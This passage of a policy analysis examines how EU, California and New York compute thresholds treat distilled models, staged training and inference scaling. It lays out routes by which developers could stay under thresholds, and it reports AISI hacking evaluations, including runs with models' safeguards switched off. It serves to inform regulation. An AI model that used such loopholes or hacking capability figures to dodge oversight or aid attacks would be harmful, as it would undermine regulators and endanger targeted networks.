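The middle row gives the EU count. The European Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". It has no specific rule for a teacher's output probabilities, but its general rule covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the forward passes that produce those probabilities clearly contribute. If the teacher generated the 10 trillion tokens instead of processing them, the rule on synthetic data would give the same total, or a higher one if the developer discarded some of the text.

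Despite the exclusion for parent models, a developer that builds the student from some of the teacher's parameters, for instance by removing layers and then distilling, has to count the compute that trained those parameters. The Commission also treats whatever a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw. An official could therefore argue that a company's own student is a later stage of its teacher. That argument is plausible for a trimmed and briefly retrained copy but much weaker for a student with new parameters and its own 10-trillion-token training run. If it succeeded in the second case, the exclusion would rarely help developers that distil their own models.

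A summary of the guidelines by the law firm DLA Piper wrongly states that a developer of a distilled model must take into account the FLOP used to create the original. The Commission's list of exclusions contradicts this. A company that followed the summary would report 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for the example student instead of 9.8 × 10^24, and would take on systemic-risk duties that the threshold does not impose.

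Under California's SB 53, the count certainly includes the 1.8 × 10^24 operations used in the student's own training. The teacher's forward passes may also count as computing power used to train the student. The statute is unclear on this, but including them would make a difference only for a run more than ten times as large. The teacher's training is almost certainly excluded. The statute counts the original training run and any later modifications a developer makes to an earlier model, and a student with its own new parameters is not a modified version of its teacher.

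### New York's repealed distillation clause

The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act counted some distilled models as frontier models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* sets out the Act's two definitions of a frontier model. One covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The other covered any model produced by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million. The New York State Senate's *S. 6953-B* defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

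The amended act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 dropped the clause and the $100 million cost condition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text of the amendment confirms this. The New York State Senate repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with one whose definition of a frontier model closely follows California's and does not mention distillation, so New York's count for the example student is now the same as California's.

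The old clause would have left it unclear whether the example student was covered, because its definition did not say whether the teacher's forward passes counted toward the student's compute cost. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned quotes a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^25 operations cost $7 million to $10 million. At that price, the student's own training would cost less than $2 million, which is below the clause's $5 million limit, but including the teacher's passes would bring the total to $7 million to $10 million. As hardware prices fell, $5 million would also have bought more compute each year.

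The requirement that the student's capabilities be similar or equivalent to the teacher's would have caused more disputes. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on the bill, asked how often a company would spend more than $5 million on distillation and get a model that close to the original. A developer could have answered almost any inquiry by pointing to a benchmark on which its student did noticeably worse. The definition also left out students as large as their teachers, and a developer could have argued that it left out reinforcement learning in which the teacher grades the student's attempts, because that is not supervised learning.

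In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm BurgherGray called the clause a trap and objected that $5 million was low enough to catch well-funded start-ups. This objection seems overstated, because the 2025 duties applied only to large developers, which the bill defined as companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up with a single $6 million student would have owned a frontier model but had none of these duties.

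### When the teacher is never released

One reply to worries about distillation is that the teacher model is itself covered, so its developer already has to manage the risks. The strength of this reply depends on whether the law covers models kept inside the company.

In the EU, a company has duties as a provider only if it has placed a model on the Union market. Harned describes a company that trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP, never markets or uses it in the EU, and sells a student model that is nearly as capable but below the threshold. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

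The European Commission has partly closed this gap. Its *General FAQ*, like the guidelines, treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in-house for a process the company needs to supply its customers. Producing the student's training data is arguably such a process, since there would be no product without it. The developer would answer that this is development work, which the definition leaves out. The Commission has a good case if the teacher keeps producing data for every update of the student, or checks the student's answers to customers. The developer's reading is probably better if it runs the teacher once and then stops using it.

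Harned also points out that the AI Act treats a model with "high-impact capabilities" as a systemic-risk model whatever its training compute. The act measures these capabilities against the most advanced models, so a student that is weaker than its secret teacher would still qualify if it matched the best models on the market. But the Commission's guidelines leave the tests for this to later legislation, so a developer has no fixed score to check its student against. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold by its own decision.

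The state laws cover the teacher model much more directly. Under New York's amended act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, whether or not they release it. A large developer's safety framework and its regular risk summaries to the state must cover frontier models that it uses only internally, and California has the same requirements. A large company that trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations therefore can't escape these laws by keeping it in-house.

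The student is outside these duties because it isn't a frontier model. A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. Nobody outside the company can use the teacher, so the company can sell the student to millions of people without publishing a transparency report on either model. The duty to report incidents doesn't cover the student either, because a critical safety incident has to involve a frontier model. A smaller company with an unreleased teacher would have hardly any duties beyond reporting incidents that involve the teacher, since the framework and the risk summaries are required only of large developers.

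### How much ability a student keeps

A second reply is that students usually fall short of their teachers, so light regulation of students may be right. The evidence on how far they fall short is thin and rather old. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. Both models are very small by today's standards.

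Pistillo and Villalobos collect several other cases. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, Orca used about a tenth of the compute of the ChatGPT model it learned from, and MiniMA used 50 times less compute than its teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. These figures compare size and compute but do not show that the students performed as well as their teachers. The paper makes one comparison at equal performance, using data from a 2023 study called MiniLLM, in which the best distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Pistillo and Villalobos's general estimate, a saving of up to about 10 times, assumes that a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher with comparable or better capabilities. They acknowledge that current estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings.

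In the example, if distillation saves a factor of 2.5 in compute, the student is about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the EU threshold would not cover either. If it saves a factor of 10, the student matches an ordinary model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be covered. The student matches an ordinary model at the threshold if the factor is about 5.6. Every student in these comparisons predates 2025, so none learned from the long worked solutions of the latest reasoning models, and Epoch AI gives no such figures for Llama 4.

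The gap between a student and its teacher also matters less the further the teacher is above the compute threshold. The teacher in the example was trained with 20 times the EU's compute threshold, so its student could be much weaker and still be as capable as many covered models. Overall scores are also a poor guide to particular dangers. A student with 97 percent of its teacher's general ability might have all of the teacher's skill at finding software flaws or very little of it, depending on which of the teacher's outputs the developer used.

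### Whether a student should inherit the teacher's count

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. A law could cover every student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, regardless of how much compute the student used. Or it could lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. If distillation reduced compute by a factor of 10, the threshold for a distilled model would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

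Covering every student of a covered teacher would stop developers from using an unreleased teacher to avoid regulation, but it would also cover many small models. A model for mobile phones with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, far below even the EU's threshold for general-purpose models. If it learned from the teacher in the example, it would count as a systemic-risk model. Pistillo and Villalobos argued that enforcement would be manageable because fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. But one teacher can have thousands of students, and they concede that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow. Orca, for example, was built by only six people. Dividing a teacher's count among its students wouldn't help, because a developer could lower each student's share by training more students.

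A lower threshold for distilled models handles small students better. The phone model would stay outside, and the example student would be covered in the EU on its own training compute. In the American states the student would fall just short, at 9.8 × 10^24 against a threshold of 10^25. But this remedy relies on a savings factor that nobody has measured well, and it needs a definition of a distilled model. Developers now train many models on at least some text that other models wrote, so a definition that set no minimum amount of such text would lower the threshold for nearly everyone.

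New York's repealed clause was better designed than either proposal in one respect, because it required both a covered teacher and a minimum amount of spending on the student. A similar rule could set the minimum in FLOP, so that falling prices would not change how much compute it takes to reach it. The rule could also presume that a student above the minimum has capabilities similar to its teacher's unless the developer shows otherwise. The EU already uses a rebuttable presumption of this kind for models above 10^25 FLOP.

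### Distilling another company's model without consent

A company can also distil a competitor's model without permission, by sending it large numbers of prompts and training its own model on the answers. The competitor's safety framework applies to the competitor's own models, and the competitor can't control what the other company builds or releases, so the argument that the teacher model is already covered fails here.

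A company that copies a competitor's model cannot know how much compute went into training it. Under the Commission's rules it doesn't need to, because the exclusion for parent models applies no matter who owns the parent. The company does have to count the forward passes that generated the text. To do this it needs the number of tokens, which it knows, and the teacher's active parameters, which it probably has to guess. A bad guess usually changes the student's total only slightly. If the example student's data included 10 billion tokens from a competitor's model with 400 billion active parameters, generating them took 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.4 percent of the student's own training compute. If the competitor's model were ten times larger, the share would be 4 percent.

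A rule that made students inherit the teacher's count would require a number this company can't obtain. The Commission's guidelines on companies that modify somebody else's model come closest to a solution. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule doesn't apply to distillation, which leaves the original unchanged, but a legislator could borrow the idea. The company would then need to know only whether the teacher is covered, which is easier to find out. According to Cooley, New York's regulator will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

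Any such rule would still rely on the company to disclose where its data came from, and a company that took the data without permission has a strong reason to hide it. New York's 2025 clause would have done little about this. It made no exception for copying without consent, but the law applied only to developers that had spent $100 million, far more than the few million dollars a company might spend on a student model.

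## Deciding when staged training makes a new model

A compute threshold applies to each model separately, so the law has to define when further training creates a new model. If every round of training created a new model with a compute count of zero, a developer could stay under any threshold by splitting training into rounds. But if the original model's full count carried over to every adaptation, a hobbyist who made minor changes to a large open model would have a covered model. This section deals with models that keep an earlier model's parameters and train them further, unlike distilled students, which usually start with new parameters.

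### How developers train in stages

In continued pre-training, a developer trains a finished model on more text. This differs from fine-tuning only in the amount and choice of data, so a developer can pick either label. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a company that has a model below the compute threshold and wants a better one. It "fine-tunes" the old model on general-purpose data instead of training a larger one from scratch, and the compute used for this step alone is also below the threshold. They call this disguised retraining. Ordinary fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the pre-training compute.

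Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger model, which learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. In the studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collect, expansion saved 20 to 76 percent of the compute. The 76 percent saving was on an image model. The same method saved 39 percent on BERT-Base and 60 percent on GPT-Base, both tiny by current standards.

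Merging combines the parameters of two or more trained models, for instance by averaging them, and takes almost no compute itself. Developers also release long series of versions from one base model. Erben and colleagues say that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

### The EU's definition of one model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Any later work on the model by the provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the market), or by others on the provider's behalf, counts as development of the same model, whether it happens before or after release. A provider that estimates its model will stay below 10^25 FLOP must keep tracking the total compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

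An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), would have treated a company's modification of its own model as a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the final text, further development by the original provider never creates a new model, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out.

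A developer can't reset the compute count by calling an enlarged model new, because the compute used to train any reused parameters still counts. A merged model's count includes the compute used to train every model merged into it. Erben and colleagues object that this overstates what merging achieves, because combining two independently trained models adds their compute together without a proportional gain in capabilities. They warn that counting this way could discourage merging, a useful technique that some developers use routinely.

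The guidelines don't specify how to count the compute used to train a shared base model. Suppose a developer trains a base with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 3 × 10^23 each and merges them. Counting the base once gives 9.6 × 10^24, and counting it in both copies gives 1.86 × 10^25. The lower figure is surely right, since the developer performed those operations only once. If the developer instead sells the two copies separately, as a coding model and a chat model, they are one model under the lifecycle rule. But fine-tuning one adds nothing to the capabilities of the other, which is a good reason not to add the compute from the two fine-tuning runs together.

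The Commission's position is weakest on training after release. Recital 111 of the AI Act describes cumulative compute as covering activities meant to enhance a model "prior to deployment", so a developer could argue that updates to a model already on sale don't count. The Commission would answer that each updated version has its own deployment, and that the recital can't narrow Article 51, which refers to the cumulative computation used for training. If the Commission is right, a base model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP that receives another 10^23 FLOP of training every month will cross the threshold within a year.

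### The one-third test for other companies

Different rules apply to a downstream modifier, a company that changes somebody else's model and isn't acting on the original provider's behalf. The European Commission treats it as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers it an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

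The test is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would therefore cover light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones. The drawback is that a modification to a very large model can use a lot of compute and still stay below the one-third limit. If the original took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, another company could use 6 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it, which is six times the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

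If the modifier can't be expected to know the original's compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead:

| Original model | Limit if its compute is known | Limit if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | One third of the original's compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model | One third of the original's compute | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

If a base model's training compute is known to be 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 90 times the fallback. So a company that wants to avoid a provider's duties has a strong reason to find out or estimate the base model's compute.

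A modifier that passes the test usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one counts as one too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The evidence that a third is the right fraction is weak. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of its compute for R1, its reasoning model, on post-training. That equals a quarter of the other 80 percent, so an outside company that turned the same base into R1 would have stayed below the one-third limit. They also cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning with about 2 percent of its original compute. A gain on one benchmark doesn't show that the model improved generally, but a dangerous skill may also be narrow. The Commission says that few modifications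 may reach a third at present and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

### SB 53 on later modifications

SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to that of the original training run, with no one-third test and no definition of a model's life. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a think tank explainer, calls this total cumulative compute. The statute lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by name, which suggests that both count whatever their size, though a developer might argue that "material" lets it leave out minor fine-tuning.

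This is an improvement on the vetoed SB 1047. As Pistillo and Villalobos read that bill, fine-tuning would have counted only if the starting model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could have stopped training just below that threshold, then continued and called the rest fine-tuning.

SB 53 is much more lenient toward companies that modify other people's models. It defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, a company counts only the compute it uses itself, so one that adds 10^25 operations to another company's frontier model has no duties of its own.

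The statute also requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but it doesn't define "substantially". When a developer releases a long series of small updates, it initially decides for itself which ones require a report.

### A base modified three times

Suppose a company trains a base model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and three modifications follow, each using 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Each modification uses 30 percent of the base model's compute, so none exceeds a third, but the total is 1.71 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether the EU's systemic-risk duties apply depends on who makes the modifications and which amounts of compute the one-third test compares.

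| Who makes the modifications | Comparison | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The company that trained the base | Total for the one model | Systemic-risk model during the first modification |
| One other company | Each modification separately: at most 30% | No provider duties |
| One other company | All its modifications together: 30%, 60%, 90% | Provider of a systemic-risk model during the second modification |
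| Three other companies in turn | Each against the model it received: 30%, 23%, 19% | No provider duties for any of them |

The guidelines refer to "the modification" and don't say whether to add together several modifications by the same company. Adding them is the better reading, because a company could otherwise split any large modification into smaller ones to stay under the threshold. Once the company is a provider, the compute used to produce the parameters it started from counts toward its model, which puts the total well above 10^25 FLOP.

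With three unrelated companies, staying under the one-third threshold gets easier at every step, because each modification adds to the training compute of the next company's starting model. The original developer can fairly say that its model used only 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's best argument is that the one-third fraction is only indicative. It could say that the first modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk by taking it past 10^25 FLOP, even though the modification used only 30 percent of the original model's compute.

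The consultation draft had a rule for this case, which the final guidelines leave out. A company that modified a model below the threshold would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original compute plus its own exceeded 10^25, and if it knew the original figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. In the example, the rule would have applied to the first outside company partway through its first modification.

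In California, the same pattern arises at ten times the scale. A company that trains a base model with 9.0 × 10^25 operations and then modifies it three times uses 1.71 × 10^26 in total, and SB 53 covers the company from the first modification. If another company makes all three modifications, it uses only 8.1 × 10^25, so on the natural reading neither company is a frontier developer, although the finished model is well above the threshold.

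### Affiliates, partners and internal models

These gaps give a corporate group a reason to train the base model in one subsidiary and continue training it in another. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together to decide whether a developer is large, but has no similar wording for compute. In the EU, the group would have to show that the second subsidiary wasn't acting on the first one's behalf. That would be hard if both answered to the same managers, and the European Commission says control over the model's parameters may be an important factor. A statute could settle the matter by adding up the compute of affiliates that work on the same model.

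Partnerships between independent companies are harder to classify. If one company commissions a model from another and markets it, the first is the provider, and all the training compute counts toward its model. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself. If one company finishes a base model and sells it to another that continues the training, the second is a downstream modifier. Two companies could do the same work under either a commission or a sale, so an official would need to see the contract and find out who had planned the later stages before the base model was finished.

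Keeping the early stages in-house doesn't lower the compute count in the EU, because the compute of an unreleased base, unlike that of an unreleased teacher, counts toward the released model. The rules are less clear when a company releases an early version and keeps later ones in-house. In the example, the company could sell the base and use the three modified versions only internally. The Commission could argue that the systemic-risk duties apply because all the versions are one model, which is already on the market. The company would reply that it never marketed the version above the threshold.

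Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses but adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That wording favours the Commission, though a recital can't create a duty that isn't in the articles.

### Sparing small firms that adapt large models

Adding up all compute, whoever used it, would close most of these gaps but create the worse problem of too many regulated models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a two-person firm that fine-tuned it on a few million words of legal text would have a systemic-risk model. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. No regulator could supervise that many, and nearly all of them add little to the original.

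The draft guidelines would have partly done this. They set the limit for becoming an ordinary provider at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, regardless of the original model's size. A firm further training Llama 3.1 405B would have reached that limit after 1.2 billion tokens, by the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Under the final one-third test, it needs more than 5 trillion tokens.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose to separate these by counting fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They derive the figure from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They take a 2 percent fall in loss as the smallest improvement that a test could reliably distinguish from noise. Reaching it takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4 percent more, which they round up to 15. They think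 the rule would not affect small firms, because 15 percent of a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $15 million.

The words "in the aggregate" are the most useful part of the proposal because they stop a developer from splitting a modification into pieces. The number is less convincing because it marks the smallest detectable improvement in predicting text, which is a weak indicator of danger, and because it is based on treating fine-tuning as more pre-training.

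Another way to protect small firms is to restore the draft's rule on combined compute but apply it only to modifiers that have used at least, say, 10^24 FLOP of their own across all their modifications. At the prices Jack Clark estimated, that much compute costs up to $1 million. The rule would cover all the outside companies in the example but not the firm with the legal texts. Coordinated companies could still each stay below the floor, but they would need many partners to add much compute.

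For model expansion, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 5 × 10^25 in the United States. A more cautious version would use 2 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, to allow for the largest saving in the studies. Cumulative counting already covers expansion in stages, so the lower threshold matters only for an expanded model whose total compute is still below the ordinary threshold. The case for lowering it depends on whether savings measured on very small models hold for models thousands of times larger. A developer whose expansion saved only 20 percent would also face a threshold half or a fifth of the ordinary one.

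### Judging by change in behaviour

Compute stands in for how much a modification changes what the model does, and a regulator could try to measure that change directly. Under the AI Act, whether a change to a high-risk AI system is a "substantial modification" already depends partly on whether it alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that moves into a regulated area of use. But a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to compare against.

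Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, suggest testing the original and the modified model on four broad cognitive domains and comparing the results. They would add up the absolute differences:

distance = Σ |original level − modified level|

and treat the model as new if the distance exceeded a limit. They prefer the sum to the largest single difference because it also captures gradual change. Suppose three modifications each raise a different capability by 0.3, and the limit is 0.5. The largest difference never exceeds 0.3, but the sum reaches 0.9. The regulator would have to compare the latest version with the original, of course, and not with the version just before it.

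Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider comparing two models' answers question by question, which can reveal changes that leave overall scores the same. They favour the broader profile because question-by-question results depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. But the broader profile could miss changes that matter for safety. Fine-tuning that made a model much better at one dangerous task might barely change a profile of four domains, and training the model to stop refusing harmful requests might not change the profile at all. The researchers suggest that a profile could also include a model's tendencies, but leave the idea for later work.

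They set no limit, calling that a policy choice, and describe the testing as a moderate burden unless somebody finds less burdensome indicators. They propose looking for such indicators by modifying several models with the same method, in varying amounts, and checking whether compute, data or another measure predicts the change in behaviour. Until somebody runs those experiments, nobody knows how much a model's behaviour changes when its modification uses a third of the original compute, or whether the change is the same for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning.

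A behavioural test also comes too late to replace the compute count. It would be most useful for modifications that fall below the compute limit but still raise suspicion, for example because the company advertises large gains over the original model.

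## Allowing for computing power spent when the model is used

All the counts described so far end with training. Whoever runs a finished model can make it more capable by using more computation on each task, and none of that adds to the training total. A model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP keeps that count whether it answers in a second or works on a problem for a week. The computation used to produce its output counts only if a developer later trains a model on that output.

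### How a finished model gains ability

The simplest method is to have the model reason for longer, so it can detect a mistake and try another approach. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens, it uses 10^16 FLOP.

An operator can also run the same task many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

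1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. Repeated attempts help only if somebody can recognise a successful one, which is easy when a program passes its tests and much harder with medical advice. Real attempts also aren't independent. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a model that is too weak for a task mostly repeats its failures. Extra attempts help most when the model is competent but still fails fairly often.

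Agents combine both methods. Software around the model gives it tools and a memory, so it can work through thousands of steps. In a team of agents, several copies of the model divide the task and check one another's work.

### Ord's argument

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that these methods could break regulation by training threshold. He cites earlier research in which ten times the inference compute often improved results as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. From this he takes a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

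effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute gains the equivalent of 2.8 orders of magnitude in training compute. It would perform almost like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, while staying below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the American thresholds.

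The result depends heavily on the factor of 0.7. A model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP would need about 31 times the usual inference compute to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP. With a factor of 1.0 it would need 11 times, and with a factor of 0.5, about 120 times. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against using any single figure, because the return varies with the task and with how the operator checks the answers. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that take people a long time.

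An operator doesn't have to use extra inference compute on every task. Ord suggests that somebody might use 100,000 times as much for a few important ones. The extra compute does limit how widely anyone can use the added ability, since with a hundredfold increase per task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. That would hinder a fraud that needs millions of conversations, but it wouldn't hinder an attacker who needs to break in only once.

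Ord also notes that many methods stop helping beyond a certain point, and that a model of GPT-4's generation might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute. Getting past that point takes research and further training, but developers were making quick progress when he wrote. OpenAI's o3 had already made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

Existing thresholds don't count inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's non-statutory code for frontier AI, and found that none attaches a duty to it. The survey leaves out the American state laws, whose thresholds don't count it either.

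### How much ability the extra compute buys

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the company Irregular ran hacking tests with unusually large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt raised the success rate in AISI's tests by about the same amount. Older models' success rates had levelled off early, as Ord described, but models released from November 2025 could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers normally allowed. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

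AISI also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' time horizon for hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million.

Gains in other fields vary widely. In the AISI paper *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much more than the usual budget on five benchmarks.

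| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
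| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weak evidence about the effect of extra inference compute, because the usual budgets were already large and were less than doubled. The HealthBench result is more informative, because a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The two largest averages combine very different results from individual models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

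Feedback also increased the gain from repeated answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. An attacker can often get this feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked.

These results don't show that extra inference lets a weak model catch up with a much stronger one. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI found that GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 (2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59 percent, which would have taken GPT-4o only to 2.7.

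Results on a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, support the same conclusion. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

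None of these tests compared models on either side of a compute threshold, so Ord's jump from 10^24 to 10^27 remains an extrapolation. The gap looks most serious for a recent reasoning model just below a threshold, because such a model is trained to make use of a lot of computing power when it runs and needs only a modest gain to match models that the law covers.

### A second, lower threshold

Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, for example 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. He concedes that this would be more complex and leave fewer clear boundaries.

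A regulator would have to find out whether a developer had trained its model this way. Leading developers now do so routinely, so the lower threshold would apply to most new models. In the EU, a threshold 100 times lower than 10^25 would be 10^23, where duties for general-purpose models already begin. Almost every general-purpose reasoning model would then count as a systemic-risk model.

Two companies could also split the training. One could release a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP but no reasoning training, and the other could add the reasoning training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this added training can take very little compute, so the second company would probably stay far below the EU's one-third threshold for modifications.

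Defining the second group by behaviour might work better. A regulator could test each model above 10^24 FLOP at 1 million and 50 million tokens per task, and apply the lower threshold only if the score rose by more than a set amount. Older models whose scores level off early would stay outside the group. At AISI's average price, running 71 hacking tasks with five attempts each would cost about $3,600 at the larger token budget. The test would still miss a model that another company later trained to reason, unless that company had to repeat the test.

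### Adding expected use to the count

A law could instead count training compute plus the compute that a developer expects its customers to use. Ord writes a model's lifetime compute as the sum of training and deployment compute, where deployment compute grows with the number of parameters, the number of questions and the length of each answer. The regulator would need forecasts of the number of questions and the length of answers before release, and sales records afterwards.

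Total use is a poor sign of danger, however. With 100 billion active parameters, the model trained with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the EU threshold after 5 trillion tokens of use. A chatbot that handled 1,000 tokens a day for each of 10 million people would reach that total in 500 days. A hacking attempt might use 50 million tokens, or 0.001 percent of the total. A threshold that counted total use would therefore cover the popular chatbot but miss a model that a few customers use for attacks.

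*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a measure closer to capability, a weighted sum of logarithms:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

Ord's rule of thumb has the same form. If inference compute means the amount spent on one task, a model's popularity no longer affects the figure. But the regulator would need to know the most that anyone will spend on a task, and users can exceed a developer's limit by feeding one answer into the next request. The weights also differ between mathematics and medical advice, so one formula would rate some models too high and others too low. Ord himself objects that the present thresholds regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", while a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use the model after release.

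### Testing at a stated budget

Under this remedy, the trigger would depend on a model's score when testers allow a set amount of inference. The regulator would have to see the score, the token limit, the number of attempts, the tools and the feedback. If developers could choose the limit, they could easily game the trigger. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If the trigger were 20 percent, the developer could stay below it by testing with only 2 million tokens.

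A testing budget fixed in law would soon be too low. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined on hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. They recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, and AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when extra compute stops helping models solve harder tasks. A regulator could require testers to keep raising the budget until the score levels off. The stopping rule could be the point at which McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak, when a tenfold increase in budget would add less than 1 percentage point.

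The test must also be hard enough. AISI says that unless it limits models to 2.5 million tokens, they succeed so often on its shorter hacking tasks that it can't calculate a time horizon. A flat curve near the maximum score means only that the test has no harder tasks left.

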